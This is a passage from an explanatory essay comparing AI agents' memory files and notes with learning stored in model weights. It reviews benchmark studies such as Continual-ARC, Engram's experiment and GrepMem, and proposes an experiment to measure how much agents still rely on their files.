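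A harder problem arises when one model learns from many customers. Patel expects enormous benefits from copies of a model that do different jobs and pool what they learn. But a law firm would not want its agent's experience pooled with a rival's. Separate weights for each customer protect the firm's secrets but lose most of the benefit Patel expects, and they bring the storage and serving costs of any per-user memory. Shared notes can leak secrets too, but a person can read a note before deciding to share it.

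The company Letta argues that agents can learn continually by improving the text they read, without changes to the model. *Ingest*, a set of critical notes on Letta's article, points out that the advantages Letta claims for text apply to almost any version-controlled file. It also calls Letta's evidence thin, because the article doesn't show that Letta's way of maintaining memory works better than simpler ones.

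Letta's position is stronger if "text" includes programs. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play video games without changing its weights. An early version kept notes in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. It guessed that a bar on the screen showed how many moves it had left, filed this under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and never questioned it again. A later version wrote its rules as code and ran them against the recorded history of the game, so it could tell from a mismatch that a rule needed revising. Code can store skills as well as facts, because the agent can run it again.

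Keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting either. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested agents whose model stayed the same while their harness gained new tools, skills and specialist subagents. Some agents then did worse on tasks they had previously solved, by as much as 34.7%, apparently because the extra options interfered.

### Notes and weights on the same puzzles

Most studies test either notes or training, which makes the two hard to compare. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores both on one scale. Its authors work at Unify, which builds agent systems.

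The benchmark uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. Over 200 rounds, an agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so remembering an old answer doesn't help. The agent can ask for up to eight examples of the rule, losing one point for each. It also loses a point for each wrong answer, and an agent that gives eight wrong answers loses the maximum of 16 points.

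After the last round, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it two tests. One has new grids for the 25 familiar puzzles, and the other has 100 puzzles it has never seen. They compare the agent's average cost, $U$, with the cost $U_0$ of the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle:

$$S=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

The table shows the percentage of points that memory saves for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. For example, an agent that uses 12 points without memory and 9 with it saves 25%.

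| What the agent keeps | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance | 34% | None measurable |
| The examples it has paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

The second and last rows make the most useful comparison because GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, was the teacher in both. In one, GLM wrote notes for Qwen. In the other, Qwen played and was trained to imitate what GLM would have done in each situation Qwen reached. Only training helped with new puzzles. On familiar puzzles, saved programs did slightly better than training, but the difference is within the margin of error.

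Stronger models could use notes well, but only after someone told them what to write. GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72% on familiar puzzles in three different harnesses once its instructions told it to write, test and reuse a program for each one, but it saved nothing measurable on new puzzles. All the familiar puzzles are built from a library of 160 basic operations. An agent could in principle have noted these operations and applied them to new puzzles, but none of the agents that relied on notes managed to do so.

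This is the best evidence so far that training can teach something notes don't, but part of the gain had little to do with the puzzles. Untrained Qwen was bad at using the harness, solving 18 of the 100 new puzzles with it, compared with 31 in a simpler set-up with no tools. Written guidance raised its score in the harness to between 22 and 33, and training raised it to between 47 and 52. About 13 points of the gain from training could therefore come from learning to use the harness, and the rest from getting better at the puzzles or absorbing the teacher's guidance.

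Training on more people's puzzles also helped. With two users, each contributing 25 different puzzles, the saving on new puzzles rose to 40%, and Lorica reports a solve rate of about 62%. Training on four users' puzzles brought no further gain.

The agent also needed a stronger model whose reasoning it could copy during training. Attempts to train it from its own results, or from its own improved answers, failed. The strongest models have nothing stronger to copy, so the experiment doesn't show how they could learn while they work. Lenton and colleagues did not train the weights of any large model either, but they expect harnesses to become thin layers that mainly train the model inside them, with fewer and fewer files.

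### Training a model to use its notes

Engram, a start-up founded in 2025, trains models on its customers' information. Its founders include the lead authors from Cartridges and Meta's sparse-memory study. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, two of the founders want to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model has as much knowledge of the company as someone who has worked there for several years. Yet Engram's own experiment, *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), gives one of the best reasons to keep memory files.

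The experiment used three document collections: an invented law firm's files (about 100 million tokens), an invented office-supplies business's data, and Engram's own internal workspace. A separate agent wrote notes on each collection. Engram then used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter for an open-weight model that could read the notes and the original files. The reward function rewarded correct answers and penalized cost. The notes stayed fixed during training, and the trained agent never wrote any of its own.

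Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the untrained model with the same notes. The trained models also beat frontier models that had the notes. Engram reports that training costs roughly 5% to 30% as much as building a good text memory, and that cheaper answers recover this cost within days, though that would depend on how many questions people ask.

After 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, a model trained on the first version still did better than an untrained one. Engram concludes that the model had learned how to use notes in general, including which ones to read and when to check the original files.

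That explanation is reasonable, because a model that had mainly memorised the notes should have lost much of its advantage. But Engram trained and tested each model on questions about the same collection, so knowledge of the law firm or the business may have helped too. A stricter test would give the trained model another company's notes. Engram also has a strong interest in the result, because it sells systems like this and launched with $98 million in funding, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

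Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) report similar results in an academic study, *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B under five ways of managing its context. With their own method, GrepMem, the model's weights again hold the skill of searching, while the facts stay in a complete plain-text log that the agent searches for patterns of characters, without vectors or an index. On ContextBench, one of their tests, GrepMem answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly, while methods that discard information reached at most 21%. On a series of research questions, it beat a trained summariser by 8.8 points.

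### Replacement, division of labour, or a record

Learning in the weights could lead to at least three outcomes for memory files, and different evidence would favour each. People often debate only whether to keep the files or drop them.

| Outcome | What the files do | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Nothing | After months of work, an agent does as well without its files as with them, even on facts that changed that day, and people can check, correct and transfer its learning without them |
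| Division of labour | Hold facts, rules and exact records, while the weights hold skill | Training and files together keep beating either one alone, as models improve and facts change |
| Files as a record | Let people audit, correct and retrain an agent that no longer reads them | The agent does as well without its files, but people still need them to find errors or move its learning to a new model |

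A fairly simple experiment could separate division of labour from the other two. Researchers would test the same model with and without training, and with and without its files. If $A_{\text{both}}$ is the accuracy of the trained model with its files and $A_{\text{weights}}$ is its accuracy without them, the value of the files to the agent is

$$G=A_{\text{both}}-A_{\text{weights}}$$

A large $G$ means the agent still needs the files. If $G$ stayed close to zero for months, on changing facts as well as stable ones, the agent could do without them. The experiment should run on a real job, because a fixed set of documents makes learning in the weights look easier than it is.

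Even then, accuracy alone couldn't show whether learning in the weights had replaced memory files or whether companies still needed the files as a record. That depends on whether a company could find out why its agent had made a mistake, undo one lesson without affecting others, and carry the rest to a new model. Translation tools or better unlearning could help with the first two, but for now a company that changed models would probably have to retrain from the text.
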